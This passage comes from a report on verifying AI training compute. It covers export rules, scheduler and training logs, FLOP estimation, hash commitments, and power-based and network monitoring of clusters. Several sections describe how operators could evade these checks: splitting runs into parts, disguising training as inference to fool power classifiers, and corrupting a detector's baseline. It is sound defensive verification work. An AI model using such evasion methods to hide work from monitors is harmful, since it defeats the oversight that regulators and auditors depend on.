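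After the sale, the provider can learn a lot without reading the customer's code. Its billing records show how many chips the customer had and for how long. *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* (Jacobs) lists measurements that fleet software collects, including chip utilisation, memory bandwidth use, traffic between servers, and power consumption, including short spikes. Heavy, regular traffic among hundreds of servers suggests that they are working together on one large job. These measurements can't show what data a model learned from.

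An auditor can use the rental bill alone to estimate the most computation a customer could have done. A customer that rents 4,000 H100s for 90 days has bought 8.6 million chip-hours, enough for about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. If it rents a third of the chips from each of three providers, each provider sees capacity for only 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold. The auditor therefore has to combine all the providers' records and total the rentals for each ultimate owner.

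### The licensing rule for foreign data centres

Until recently, US export controls did not clearly cover rented compute. BIS advised in 2009 and 2014 that selling computing capacity was not an export, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies already needed a licence to buy advanced chips anywhere in the world, as BIS (2026) confirmed in May, but they could apparently rent the same chips in Malaysia or Singapore. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links this gap to a sharp rise in chip imports to Southeast Asia.

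BIS first addressed remote users in a narrower rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which has been in force since January and allows case-by-case approval of H200 exports to China. Under the Federal Register text, the company receiving the chips must use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to prevent unauthorised remote use. The exporter must also identify its customers' remote users in certain countries.

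The much broader Remote Access rule followed on 16 November 2026. It took effect on 19 November, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms, with public comments open until 19 January 2027. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to their foreign subsidiaries. The requirement also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after receiving the chips, because BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer even if the chips don't move. The rule exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems if the exporter reports the arrangement.

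The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100's TPP is about 15,800 with either 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so the rule avoids the 2023 executive order's ambiguity about number formats. The limit equals about 760 H100s. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate of 750.

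The limit is low compared with the thresholds for training runs, since a cluster at the limit would need about a year to perform 10^25 FLOP. It also counts the capacity of "linked" data centres that share workloads. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s at each of ten sites and stay below the limit at each one. Together, the 7,000 chips could perform about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days if the sites had good enough connections. The linking provision covers such a run, but a provider can apply it only if the provider knows about the other nine sites.

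According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters should obtain and keep records of the data centre's customer checks to comply with the rule, including whether companies or people from the restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control its customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before shipping. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS will presume in such a case that the exporter knew of a violation. Data centres that were already serving the restricted companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

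The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Recipients with US headquarters or a US parent company are exempt if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report. The report lists the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. An auditor could compare the reported quantities with a site's equipment list. But the report doesn't have to include serial numbers, so the auditor couldn't tell whether the chips in the racks are the ones reported.

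The rule may not survive a legal challenge in its present form. WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the authority to regulate computing services provided by foreign companies. BIS had itself supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers, which passed the House in January 2026 but has not become law. BIS now argues that its 2023 rule already covered renting chips to Chinese companies. Nvidia supports a law that would give the new rule explicit authority, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

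The rule mainly helps auditors of training runs by giving foreign data centres a strong commercial reason to document who their customers are and who owns them. It doesn't require the data centres to record which jobs those customers run.

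## Reading a cluster's job and training records

Most operators record their jobs even when no law requires it, because engineers need the records to find faults and managers need them to divide the costs. Scher and Thiergart suggest that each data centre keep a registry of what its chips did, which an auditor could check. An operator could compile most of this registry from the following records.

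| Record | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler log | Who ran a job, on which chips and for how long | What the job computed |
| Training log | Steps, tokens, settings and the model's error (the loss) at each step | Whether the values are true |
| Checkpoints | The weights at certain steps | What happened between those steps |
| Data manifest | Names, sizes and hashes of the data files | What the files contain |
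| Code and settings | The training method | Whether the job really used this version |
| Storage log | Which job read or wrote a file, and when | What the job did with it |
| Network log | How much data moved between which machines | The content of the data |
| Power meters and bills | The energy a hall or site used | Which job used it |

These records are more useful together than separately. Suppose the scheduler shows that a job ran on 40,000 chips from 3 March to 12 May. The training log should start and stop on the same dates and pause whenever the scheduler shows a restart. The storage log should show the job's servers writing the checkpoints, and the code repository should still contain the version that the job loaded. An operator who invented this job would have to make all these records agree.

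Some development teams already connect their records in this way. *FSPO* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with a limited compute budget, describes a procedure in which every stage must produce a receipt before the next starts. An early receipt fixes the code, settings, model and data, and a later one combines the scheduler's, trainer's and evaluator's records into a summary of chip-hours and tokens. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report on further training of the DeepSeek-V4 models, describes a manifest for each of five stages, from continued pre-training to evaluation. The team keeps one copy of each manifest next to the files and another in a central registry. Comparing the copies would reveal careless changes but not deliberate ones, because the same people control both.

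An auditor has to secure these records early. According to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026), nobody can reconstruct the history of a training run afterwards, because ordinary training gives slightly different results each time. A developer can make a run fully repeatable by fixing the order of every operation, as *OPEN-1B* (2026) did for one run, but otherwise repeating the run won't recover a deleted record.

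On a rented cluster, the auditor can also compare the cloud provider's bill with the customer's scheduler log. This comparison is much less useful if the developer and the provider belong to the same group. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) note in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so European regulators would often need help from other governments to get the provider's data.

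Erben and colleagues consider a separate log for each chip too unwieldy to submit, because hardware fails so often on a cluster of 100,000 chips. They suggest that regulators accept averages for the number of chips, utilisation and running time. Averages are enough to estimate the compute of an honest run, but they could hide a few thousand chips diverted from the declared job. The operator could submit averages but keep the detailed logs, and open them for hours that the auditor picks at random.

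### Two ways to calculate training compute

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which models the AI Act covers and how to measure their training compute. The annex describes the two calculations already applied to Llama 3. The hardware-based calculation multiplies chip-hours by peak speed and utilisation, and the architecture-based one multiplies six FLOP by the number of weights and the number of training tokens.

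The factor of six applies to ordinary language models. For each token, producing a prediction takes about two operations per weight (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to change the weights takes about four more.

Suppose the operator of the 100,000-chip cluster used 40,000 of its chips for 70 days to train a model with 400 billion weights on 40 trillion tokens. It declares a utilisation of 40%. Seventy days are about 6.05 million seconds, so the two calculations are

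40,000 × 6.05 × 10^6 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 9.7 × 10^25 FLOP

6 × 4 × 10^11 × 4 × 10^13 = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The results agree because both calculations estimate the same work, one from the chips' capacity and the other from the model's requirements. This agreement may be weaker evidence than it looks, because engineers usually calculate utilisation from the number of tokens a job processes per second. If the operator calculated its 40% this way, the hardware figure already depends on the architecture formula, and the two results would agree even if the token count were false.

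The auditor should therefore take the chip-hours from the scheduler or the bill and the tokens from the training log and data manifest, then calculate the utilisation independently. In this case, 67.2 million chip-hours at full speed would be 2.42 × 10^26 FLOP, and 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP is 39.7% of that. Erben and colleagues give a usual range of 20 to 60% for language models. Other jobs on the same cluster are a better comparison because they used the same chips and network.

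The word "utilisation" can cause mistakes. Many monitoring programs use it for the share of time a chip is busy, which may be close to 100% when the chip does only 40% of its peak arithmetic. Repeated work can also affect estimates. Developers save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later, and the European Commission allows providers to leave this repeated work out of their compute count. If a job repeated every prediction step, its chips would perform about eight operations per weight and token instead of six. A hardware estimate that included the repetition would come to 1.28 × 10^26 FLOP for the same run.

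Providers may use either method, as long as they believe the result is within 30% of the true figure and document their assumptions and uncertainties. A 30% margin around 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP extends from 6.7 × 10^25 to 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP. That margin is sensible for deciding whether a model is far above or below a threshold. It is very wide for an auditor looking for hidden work, because 30% of this run is 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP, almost three times the European threshold.

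### What a gap between the two results suggests

Erben and colleagues compared both methods for 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough information. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, and other work they cite found differences of up to a factor of two. They would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. That limit is too generous for an auditor with access to the logs, who can find the cause of a much smaller gap.

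Suppose the scheduler still shows 67.2 million chip-hours, but the training log lists only 20 trillion tokens. The architecture method then gives 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and the implied utilisation drops to 20%. The cluster may have been slow (the *Beam Model Technical Report* gave 21% for steady pre-training), or the operator may have spent half of the chip-hours on another model. The training step times help distinguish these explanations. If every step took twice as long as in similar jobs, the cluster was slow. If the steps took the usual time but the log has pauses adding up to 35 days, the auditor needs to know what the chips did during those pauses.

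A gap in the other direction has different causes. With 80 trillion tokens, the same chip-hours would imply a utilisation of 79%, well above the usual range. The job may have used 8-bit numbers, which would double the chips' peak speed and bring utilisation down to 40%. Or the model may use only some of its weights for each token, as a mixture-of-experts model does, and the operator may have put the total number of weights into the formula. If neither explanation applies, the scheduler log may be missing some of the chips.

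Erben and colleagues suggest combining the two estimates by taking their geometric mean, the square root of their product. This makes the reported figure less sensitive to errors in either method, but an auditor should still explain why the estimates differ. For example, estimates of 8 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP have a geometric mean of 9.8 × 10^25, which is below 10^26 even though one estimate is clearly above it.

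### A result just below a threshold

At 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the example run is far above the European threshold but only 4% below California's threshold of 10^26, so small changes can put it above both.

| Change to the example | Method | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation of 41.4% instead of 40% | Hardware | 1.00 × 10^26 |
| Three more days on the same chips, for fine-tuning | Hardware | 1.01 × 10^26 |
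| A more detailed count of operations | Architecture | 1.03 × 10^26 |
| Upper end of the 30% European margin | Architecture | 1.25 × 10^26 |

The third row uses a correction that Erben and colleagues give for Llama 3. The short formula omits the operations that relate the tokens in a text to one another, which make up a larger share of the total as texts get longer. Including them raises the total for Llama 3 from 3.8 × 10^25 to 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP. The same proportional correction would take the example run over the Californian threshold.

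A developer that reports 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP may have stopped there to avoid extra duties, which the law allows. But a developer that went slightly over the threshold has a reason to choose the method and rounding that give a lower figure. The auditor should ask for the detailed operation count, the origin of the starting weights, and the records of all later training. The plan from before the run is also useful, and Erben and colleagues expect developers to know the intended chips, utilisation, data size and duration before they commit resources to pre-training. If the plan allowed for 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP and the developer reports 9.6 × 10^25, it should be able to explain what changed.

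### Testing published figures

An auditor can estimate a training run's chip-hours before seeing the developer's logs. At Meta's reported utilisation of 38 to 43%, the Llama 3 run needed 25 to 28 million chip-hours by the shorter operation count and up to 30 million by the detailed one. The total in the scheduler log should be somewhat higher, since restarts also take time. A total of 50 million would imply a utilisation of only about 21%, and the auditor would have to ask what else the chips were doing.

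Model H, one of the eight anonymous models in the European Commission's annex, is harder to explain. It is a language model with 1 billion weights, and its developer published a figure of 370,000 H100 hours. The annex assumes 50% utilisation and arrives at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. By the architecture method, a model of that size would need 108 trillion training tokens to reach this total, but the largest data sets among the annex's other language models have 36 trillion.

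If Model H was also trained on 36 trillion tokens, its training took 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP, and the utilisation was about 16% instead of 50%. This is possible because small models can be inefficient on large clusters. The developer may also have used a larger model as a teacher, which takes chip-hours that a formula based only on the small model's weights doesn't count. The annex doesn't give Model H's token count, so a reader can't tell which explanation is right. An auditor could find out by checking the training log for the number of tokens and the scheduler log for any other model running at the same time.

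### Deciding which work counts

Even with a perfect log, auditors can't total a model's training compute until the parties agree on which jobs belong to the model. The European Commission counts all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, except that providers may leave out evaluations, exploratory experiments, the training of a teacher model, and the training of separate models that score outputs. Providers must count the compute used to generate synthetic data, including examples they discard, so if a developer generates 100 examples and keeps ten, the compute for all 100 counts.

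However, compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data doesn't count toward the declared total. A developer that used 2 × 10^25 FLOP to generate a data set could therefore reduce its total by that amount by publishing the data. The chips would have done the same work either way, so an auditor who wants to account for chip-hours has to keep a second total that includes the exempt compute.

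Experts also disagree about how to count the compute for models built from older ones. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 10^25 FLOP each and combines them into one mixture-of-experts model. The European guidelines count the compute behind all the weights, which gives 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, 10^25 FLOP, because combining models doesn't necessarily create new capabilities. They concede that developers could use their rule to hide compute and that regulators might then have to change it. For an auditor, adding up the components is safer, since a developer could otherwise divide a large project into parts and report only one of them.

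Erben and colleagues also propose that developers shouldn't have to track in detail minor techniques that together use less than 20% of a model's compute. In the example run, 20% is 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. This exemption would save paperwork for a regulator that only wants to identify the largest models. An auditor looking for undeclared training couldn't accept it, because the exempt work could be larger than a whole run at the European threshold.

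### What the records show about purpose

The scheduler and storage logs often reveal what kind of job a cluster ran, and the code and data can confirm it.

| Kind of job | Typical pattern in the logs | Code and data |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Thousands of chips work together for weeks and save regular checkpoints | Very large general data set |
| Fine-tuning | A shorter job begins by loading an existing checkpoint | Small set of chosen examples |
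| Reinforcement learning | Some chips generate attempts while others update the weights and send them back | Tasks, scoring program, stored attempts |
| Inference | Many separate jobs load the weights and save no checkpoints | Requests and outputs |

These patterns are less clear for work that resembles two kinds of job. For example, generating synthetic data looks like serving customers, except that the outputs go into a training set instead of to users. The auditor can best tell the two apart by checking the storage log to see whether a training job later read the output files.

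As Shavit warns, an auditor who knows the kind of job still can't tell what the model is for. Suppose an operator trains two models with the same number of weights, each on 40,000 chips for 70 days. For the second model, it replaces 1% of the training text, or 400 billion tokens, with code for breaking into computers. The scheduler logs, the electricity bills and both estimates of training compute would be the same for the two models.

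The difference can also be too small to notice in the compute total. Erben and colleagues estimate that one stage of fine-tuning for Tülu 405B, an openly documented model based on Llama 3, took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, which the 100,000-chip cluster could perform in about 12 seconds. Pre-training had taken almost 100,000 times as much compute. The fine-tuning stage still raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. A similar stage could teach a model a dangerous skill, and an auditor who checked only chip-hours would not detect it.

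The auditor has to start with the data manifest. A useful manifest lists the source, size and hash of every file and its share of the training mixture. The auditor can open a file, check that its hash matches the manifest, and search its contents. Names alone are weak evidence, since a folder called "code" could contain anything from homework exercises to attack programs. The training settings show how the developer used the data, for example how many steps used reinforcement learning and what the scoring program rewarded.

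Testing the trained model provides evidence that doesn't depend on the manifest's accuracy. If the manifest lists no material on computer attacks but the model scores very well on a test of attack skills, the auditor should examine the data again. Good general programming skills might explain the score, so it doesn't prove that the manifest is false.

Tests can also cast doubt on the declared compute. Models trained with more compute generally predict text better, and Erben and colleagues suggest using this relationship for spot checks. A model that performs far better than expected for its declared compute may have had more training than the developer reported, or it may have had better data or learned from a larger model. As training methods improve, a good result becomes weaker evidence of hidden compute.

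### How records can mislead

A scheduler's job number is a poor way to define a training run, because some schedulers assign a new number each time a run restarts after a failure. If failures are proportional to the number of chips, the rate that Salpekar and colleagues reported for 100,000 chips would mean one failure every 45 minutes on 40,000 chips, or about 2,200 restarts in 70 days. An accurate log could therefore show a run of 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP as more than 2,000 jobs of around 4 × 10^22 FLOP each.

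An operator could also hide the size of the example run by reporting it as ten models of 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP each, all below the European threshold. To detect this, the auditor has to trace the checkpoints. If job B loaded the last weights that job A saved, the two belong to the same run, whatever the operator calls them. The auditor can normally see this connection in the storage log, unless the operator moved the file by another route. Shavit suggests a stronger rule requiring every run to begin with random weights that a known generator produces from a short starting number, the seed. The auditor can then use the seed to reproduce the weights and check that the run began with them.

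This rule would also reveal continued training of an older model, although many developers have good reasons to start from existing weights and would need an exception. The starting loss in the training log is a simpler sign. A new model with random weights does no better than guessing among all the tokens in its vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, its loss starts near 11.8, the natural logarithm of 128,000, and typically falls to around 2 during a long run. If the log starts near 2, the model almost certainly had earlier training, which the auditor has to add to the total. The operator could invent the first part of the log, so the auditor should also ask for the first checkpoint.

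Missing experiments are harder to interpret because European law allows developers to leave some experiments out of the declared total. A developer needn't count an experiment that only shows that a method works, unless the final model uses the experiment's weights. A developer could label a large run as exploratory and use its weights months later. The auditor should therefore ask for a list of all large experiments, including failed ones, and check whether any later job read their checkpoints.

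Reinforcement learning causes a different problem, because the same project generates text and trains on it. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero is an extreme case. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and about 10^11 to train on that move, according to Erben and colleagues. An auditor who counted only the training would have missed more than 99% of the compute. Language models use much less compute to generate text than AlphaGo Zero used to search for moves, but the error can still be large.

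Suppose the 400-billion-weight model generates 1 trillion tokens of attempts, and the developer trains it on the best tenth. Generation runs at 10% utilisation and training at 40%.

| Part of the job | FLOP | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Generating 1 trillion tokens | 8.0 × 10^23 | 2.2 million |
| Training on 100 billion tokens | 2.4 × 10^23 | 0.17 million |
| Total | 1.04 × 10^24 | 2.4 million |

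An auditor who looked only at the training log would find less than a quarter of the FLOP. One who multiplied all the chip-hours by a utilisation of 40% would get 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, more than three times the correct figure. To avoid both mistakes, the operator has to record the two kinds of work separately, which is easy if they run on separate chips. If they share chips, Erben and colleagues warn that ordinary tools can't measure the utilisation of each process, so the auditor has to calculate the compute from the number of tokens generated and trained on.

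### How long to keep the records

An auditor can only compare records that still exist. If the operator saves a checkpoint every hour and follows the common practice of keeping the last three, it will finish a 70-day run with checkpoints from only the last three hours. Shavit wants operators to keep training transcripts until an inspector has examined them. With annual audits, an operator might have to keep a January run's records for well over a year.

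Most of the records take up little space. A training log with a million steps, at a kilobyte per step, fits on a memory stick. Checkpoints are much larger. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a design for auditing outsourced fine-tuning, lists what an operator has to save besides the weights: the values the software uses to adjust them, the position in the data, the learning-rate schedule and the state of the random-number generator. At 14 bytes per weight, one such checkpoint of the example model takes up 5.6 terabytes. Hourly checkpoints for 70 days would take up 9.4 petabytes, and daily ones about 0.4 petabytes.

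A retention rule could therefore require operators to keep logs, manifests and code for several years, one checkpoint a day until the audit ends, and more frequent checkpoints only for periods that the auditor selects. *SciCheck* (2026) describes a similar way to save space. Its method records a single hash for all the checkpoints in an epoch (one pass through the training data) and then keeps only the segments drawn for checking, so the storage never has to hold more than one epoch. A large pre-training run may go through most of its data only once, so an operator would have to use shorter periods, such as a day. The auditor would also have to make selections during the run.

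Some records for older models are already gone. Providers that put a model on the European market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission accepts that some information about these models' training data may no longer be available, but expects providers to disclose and justify the gaps. An auditor may then have no better evidence than the provider's explanation.

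### Hash commitments

A hash commitment lets an auditor detect whether an operator has changed a file before handing it over. The operator first runs the file through a public formula that produces a short code, often 32 bytes long, and gives the code to the auditor. Changing a single character of the file produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same one. When the operator later hands over the file, the auditor recalculates the code and compares the two.

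The code doesn't reveal the file, but an auditor could guess a short record, such as a learning rate, and test the guess. The operator prevents this by adding a random number, the salt, before calculating the code. Xia and colleagues use salted hashes for every training step and link them in a chain, so each step's code depends on the one before it. Anyone who altered step 500,000 would also have to replace every later code.

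The software also combines the codes in a Merkle tree. It hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until only one code, the root, remains. An operator that has sent the auditor the root of a million records can later prove that any one record was among them by supplying that record and about 20 other codes, without disclosing the other 999,999 records. These techniques are older than their use in AI. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) cites Certificate Transparency, a public logging system for website certificates that uses the same kind of tree.

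The protection a commitment gives depends on when the operator makes it. Suppose an operator does a forbidden run from March to May and learns in June that an auditor is coming. Without commitments, it can spend June rewriting ten weeks of logs. If it had to send the auditor a code every midnight, it would have needed to falsify each day's records by the end of that day, without knowing which days the auditor would examine or what other evidence would turn up. A single code sent after the run gives much less protection, because the operator can finish the false history first. *OVIG* (2026), a design for checking training, has the provider commit after training but before a random draw decides which parts the checkers will examine. The provider can't tailor its evidence to the draw, but it can still choose what to commit.

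The auditor also has to make sure that the commitments are complete, because an operator could leave a job out before committing to its log. A daily record should therefore list every registered chip as working on a named job, idle, in repair or switched off. The auditor should accept only one code per day, since an operator that could commit to two versions would later open the more convenient one.

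Shavit would also have the operator commit to the training data and settings before the run starts. This makes it much harder to invent a history for a model afterwards, because the operator doesn't yet know what weights the run will produce. Reinforcement learning doesn't fit this scheme well, since the model creates its training data during the run. The operator could still commit to the tasks and the scoring program in advance, and then to each batch of attempts before training on it.

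Developers could start making commitments before any law or treaty requires them. Shavit suggests that companies publish hashes of the training transcripts from their large runs now. This would cost little and reveal no secrets, and it would give a future auditor evidence the company couldn't have tailored to the audit. The company would still have to keep the files, because nobody can recover a deleted checkpoint from its hash.

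A commitment doesn't show that a record is true. If an operator writes false loss values into its log on Monday and commits to them that night, the hashes will still match when the auditor checks them a year later. Signatures have the same limit. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a training platform that automatically signs a list of the data, the model and their hashes. A customer who rents the platform can't easily falsify that list, but an operator that controls the platform can have it sign anything. To detect a record that was false from the start, the auditor needs measurements from equipment the operator doesn't control, or has to repeat part of the computation.

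## Checking the records against power, network and chip measurements

A log with valid hashes may still have been false when it was written, so the auditor also needs measurements that the operator can't edit. If the log shows a hall of 40,000 H100s as idle for three weeks, but the auditor's own meter shows that the hall drew about 50 megawatts the whole time, the operator has to explain what used the power.

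The chips' built-in counters can't replace a separate power meter. Nvidia's chips report their power draw, temperature and memory use through software that the operator runs, and the operator could alter that software to report made-up readings or repeat readings from a day when it followed the rules. An auditor can avoid relying on this software by measuring the power supply, copying traffic from the network cables, or using chips with monitoring that is protected from tampering. A power meter is the least intrusive of these because it doesn't handle the operator's data.

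### What the power supply reveals

In a training run, thousands of chips calculate gradients and then exchange them in step, so their power draw rises and falls together. During inference, customers' requests arrive at different moments, so the servers don't all reach peak power at once. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites measurements from cloud data centres showing about 3% spare power capacity during training and about 21% during inference. On a cluster rated at 100 megawatts, training would peak at about 97 megawatts and inference at about 79.

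A single chip's power draw also follows a recognisable pattern during training. The chip mostly does arithmetic while making predictions and calculating gradients, but updating the weights mostly involves moving numbers in and out of memory, so power draw briefly dips. Inference doesn't update the weights, so it doesn't produce this dip.

The total energy is a weaker guide. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work could fit within a plausible electricity bill. The energy per operation depends on the values the chip multiplies, the number format, where the chip stores the data, and the voltage. The operator controls all of these, so the auditor has to accept a range of energy figures for any declared job. A cheating operator can run the job as cheaply as possible and spend the difference on something else:

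hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × range of energy per declared operation + range of overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

If a declared job could plausibly take 80 to 100 megawatt-hours, the operator could complete it with 80 and use the other 20 for hidden work, and the total would still be consistent with the declared job. The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared job leaves free.

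From measurements on Nvidia A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues calculated that, in the worst case, a power meter cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chips' full-speed capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. This limit is deliberately cautious, but a schedule that matched the energy use of honest work still hid at least 41%. If the auditor can re-run the declared work and observe the chips' operating settings, the limit falls to 5.9% in the most restricted case. For the 100,000-chip cluster, that is still 4.6 × 10^25 operations a quarter, more than four times the European threshold. A meter is therefore much better at detecting work in a supposedly idle hall than extra work in a busy one.

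### Classifying workloads

Workload classification uses the pattern of a signal over time, which contains more information than its total. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained a classifier on the chips' built-in counters. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around a chip's power cable, where the operator's software can't alter the signal.

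| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Nine built-in counters, read once a second | Current in the power cable, about 10 million readings a second |
| Hardware | Nine types of Nvidia chip | One H200 |
| Data | 1,404 runs | 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, 680 of disguised training |
| Classes | Training or not training | Training, inference or non-AI work |
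| Overall accuracy | 98.2% | 97% on ordinary work |
| Detection of the hardest new disguise | 43% | 48–88%, depending on the model |

Even a small error rate causes many false alarms on a large cluster. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected about 99% of training and wrongly flagged about 3% of other work. If 1,000 of 100,000 chips were secretly used for training, the classifier would flag about 990 of them and about 3,000 of the others, so three out of four alarms would be false. The auditor can reduce this problem by looking for groups of alarms, since a large training job keeps many chips busy together for days.

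A classifier that is accurate on honest work is less reliable when an operator disguises training. It learns the usual differences between training and inference, and the operator can change many of them, for example by slowing the training down or mixing it with real inference. Rahman and Tajdari tested this over five rounds, in which an evader devised new disguises and a defender then retrained the classifier. The first classifier, trained only on undisguised work, caught between 6% and 96% of the training in the first round, depending on the disguise. Retraining let it catch every disguise it had already seen. When the evader could study the classifier's internal workings, the retrained version caught only 43% to 87% of the disguises that were new to it. An operator can try several disguises on its own chips and use the best one, so an auditor should plan for the lowest detection rate.

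Of the disguises Gargiulo and Kulp tested, the hardest to detect was training only a small set of added weights and mixing this training with a lot of inference. They raised the detection rate to at least 98% by adding a rule that detects the dip in power when the weights change. Because they designed the rule for this disguise, it may work less well against new ones.

Disguises also reduced training speed by 28 to 69% in Gargiulo and Kulp's experiments. The same slowdown would lengthen a 10^26 FLOP run on the 100,000-chip cluster from 29 days to between 40 and 94. The disguise that was hardest to detect is poorly suited to pre-training because it changes so few weights, but a developer could still use it to teach an existing model a dangerous skill.

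Training across several chips seems harder to hide than training on one. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of the disguised training on up to eight chips, because the traffic between the chips provided further clues. They didn't test clusters with thousands of chips. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) considers whole data centres, with a detector that follows the rhythm of training steps even if its frequency drifts. One meter for a building would be much cheaper than a probe on every chip, but the paper tests the detector only on simulated power traces.

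### A baseline recorded under supervision

Scher and Thiergart describe another approach, which needs no examples of cheating. The auditor supervises the chips for a while, records the signals from each declared job, and labels the recordings. Later, the auditor flags any signal that doesn't match a labeled recording. To avoid being flagged, a hidden job has to resemble a particular declared job, which is harder than just not resembling training.

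*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this approach with a current probe on one H200. The declared work consisted of reading prompts, generating text and idling. A detector that had learned only from recordings of this work flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training under five kinds of disguise. In continuous use, it caught all 188 episodes of training that alternated with declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so the auditor of a large cluster would again need a way to combine the alarms.

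The baseline also reduces the uncertainty of applying a classifier to equipment it wasn't trained on. Kimpson tried two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp on the new recordings. The first, trained without disguised examples, missed one of the hidden training runs entirely. The second, trained with them, caught that run but classified all the honest prompt reading as training. The two experiments used different sampling rates and filters, which may explain part of the failure, but equipment would also vary between real data centres.

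A baseline is only useful if it contains all the declared work and nothing else. When Kimpson left idling out of the baseline, the detector raised an alarm during 99.97% of the idle time. An auditor would notice this mistake immediately. Including training in the baseline is more dangerous because it can disable the detector without causing any alarms. Kimpson set the alarm threshold so that 5% of the windows in one set of baseline recordings scored above it. If at least 5% of those windows contain training, the threshold rises into the range of training scores. Adding 18 training windows (a minute and a half of training) to the 340 in that set reduced detection of one hidden run to zero.

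The auditor therefore has to be present for the recording and confirm which jobs are running. It also has to record on several days, because a detector using a baseline from one session wrongly flagged 29% of the same text generation on other days. Later, the auditor can ask the operator to start a known training job and check whether the detector flags it. That job has to resemble the kinds of hidden work that worry the auditor, because in Kimpson's experiment the corrupted detector still flagged ordinary training but missed the disguised run.

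An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which may have been an innocent software test. Kimpson also used only one small model, and the disguises did not adapt to the detector. A commercial cluster runs many models with constantly changing demand, so its baseline would need many more recordings. The operator would also have to arrange a new recording whenever it introduced a new kind of job.

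Probes also raise a privacy problem. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies that recovered a model's design, and even its weights, from physical signals. Their classifier worked almost as well with a sampling rate 256 times lower, so an auditor could agree to use a slower probe. That would reduce the risk of leaks but might not remove it.

### Network taps

A network tap copies the data that passes through a cable. On an optical cable, it can be a glass splitter that diverts part of the light and lets the rest through. An auditor can put taps on the connections between the data centre and the outside world, or on the much faster connections between the machines inside.

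Boundary taps capture customers' requests, the models' outputs, and the commands engineers send to the cluster. Inside taps can capture training data and checkpoints on the storage network, and gradients on the network between the chips. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that boundary taps would add less than 0.01% to the upfront cost of a data centre, compared with 0.2 to 1.5% for inside taps. For a $10 billion data centre, that is less than $1 million for boundary taps and $20 million to $150 million for inside taps. The inside taps would probably have to record random samples because the traffic is too heavy to capture in full. Copper cables, common over short distances, are much harder to tap than optical ones.

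It makes sense to start with network taps at the data center's boundary, but a training run doesn't have to send much data across that boundary until someone wants to use the results. An auditor who recorded only the amount of traffic could miss a run whose weights never left the building.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, the Oxford design from April 2026, uses boundary taps to check the content as well.

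1. The operator routes every outside connection through a gateway at the boundary, and the parties make sure that the cluster has no other way to communicate.
2. The gateway replaces changeable details in the packet headers with random numbers, which devices from both parties generate together. It also sends packets out on a fixed schedule. This makes it harder to hide messages in the headers or the timing.
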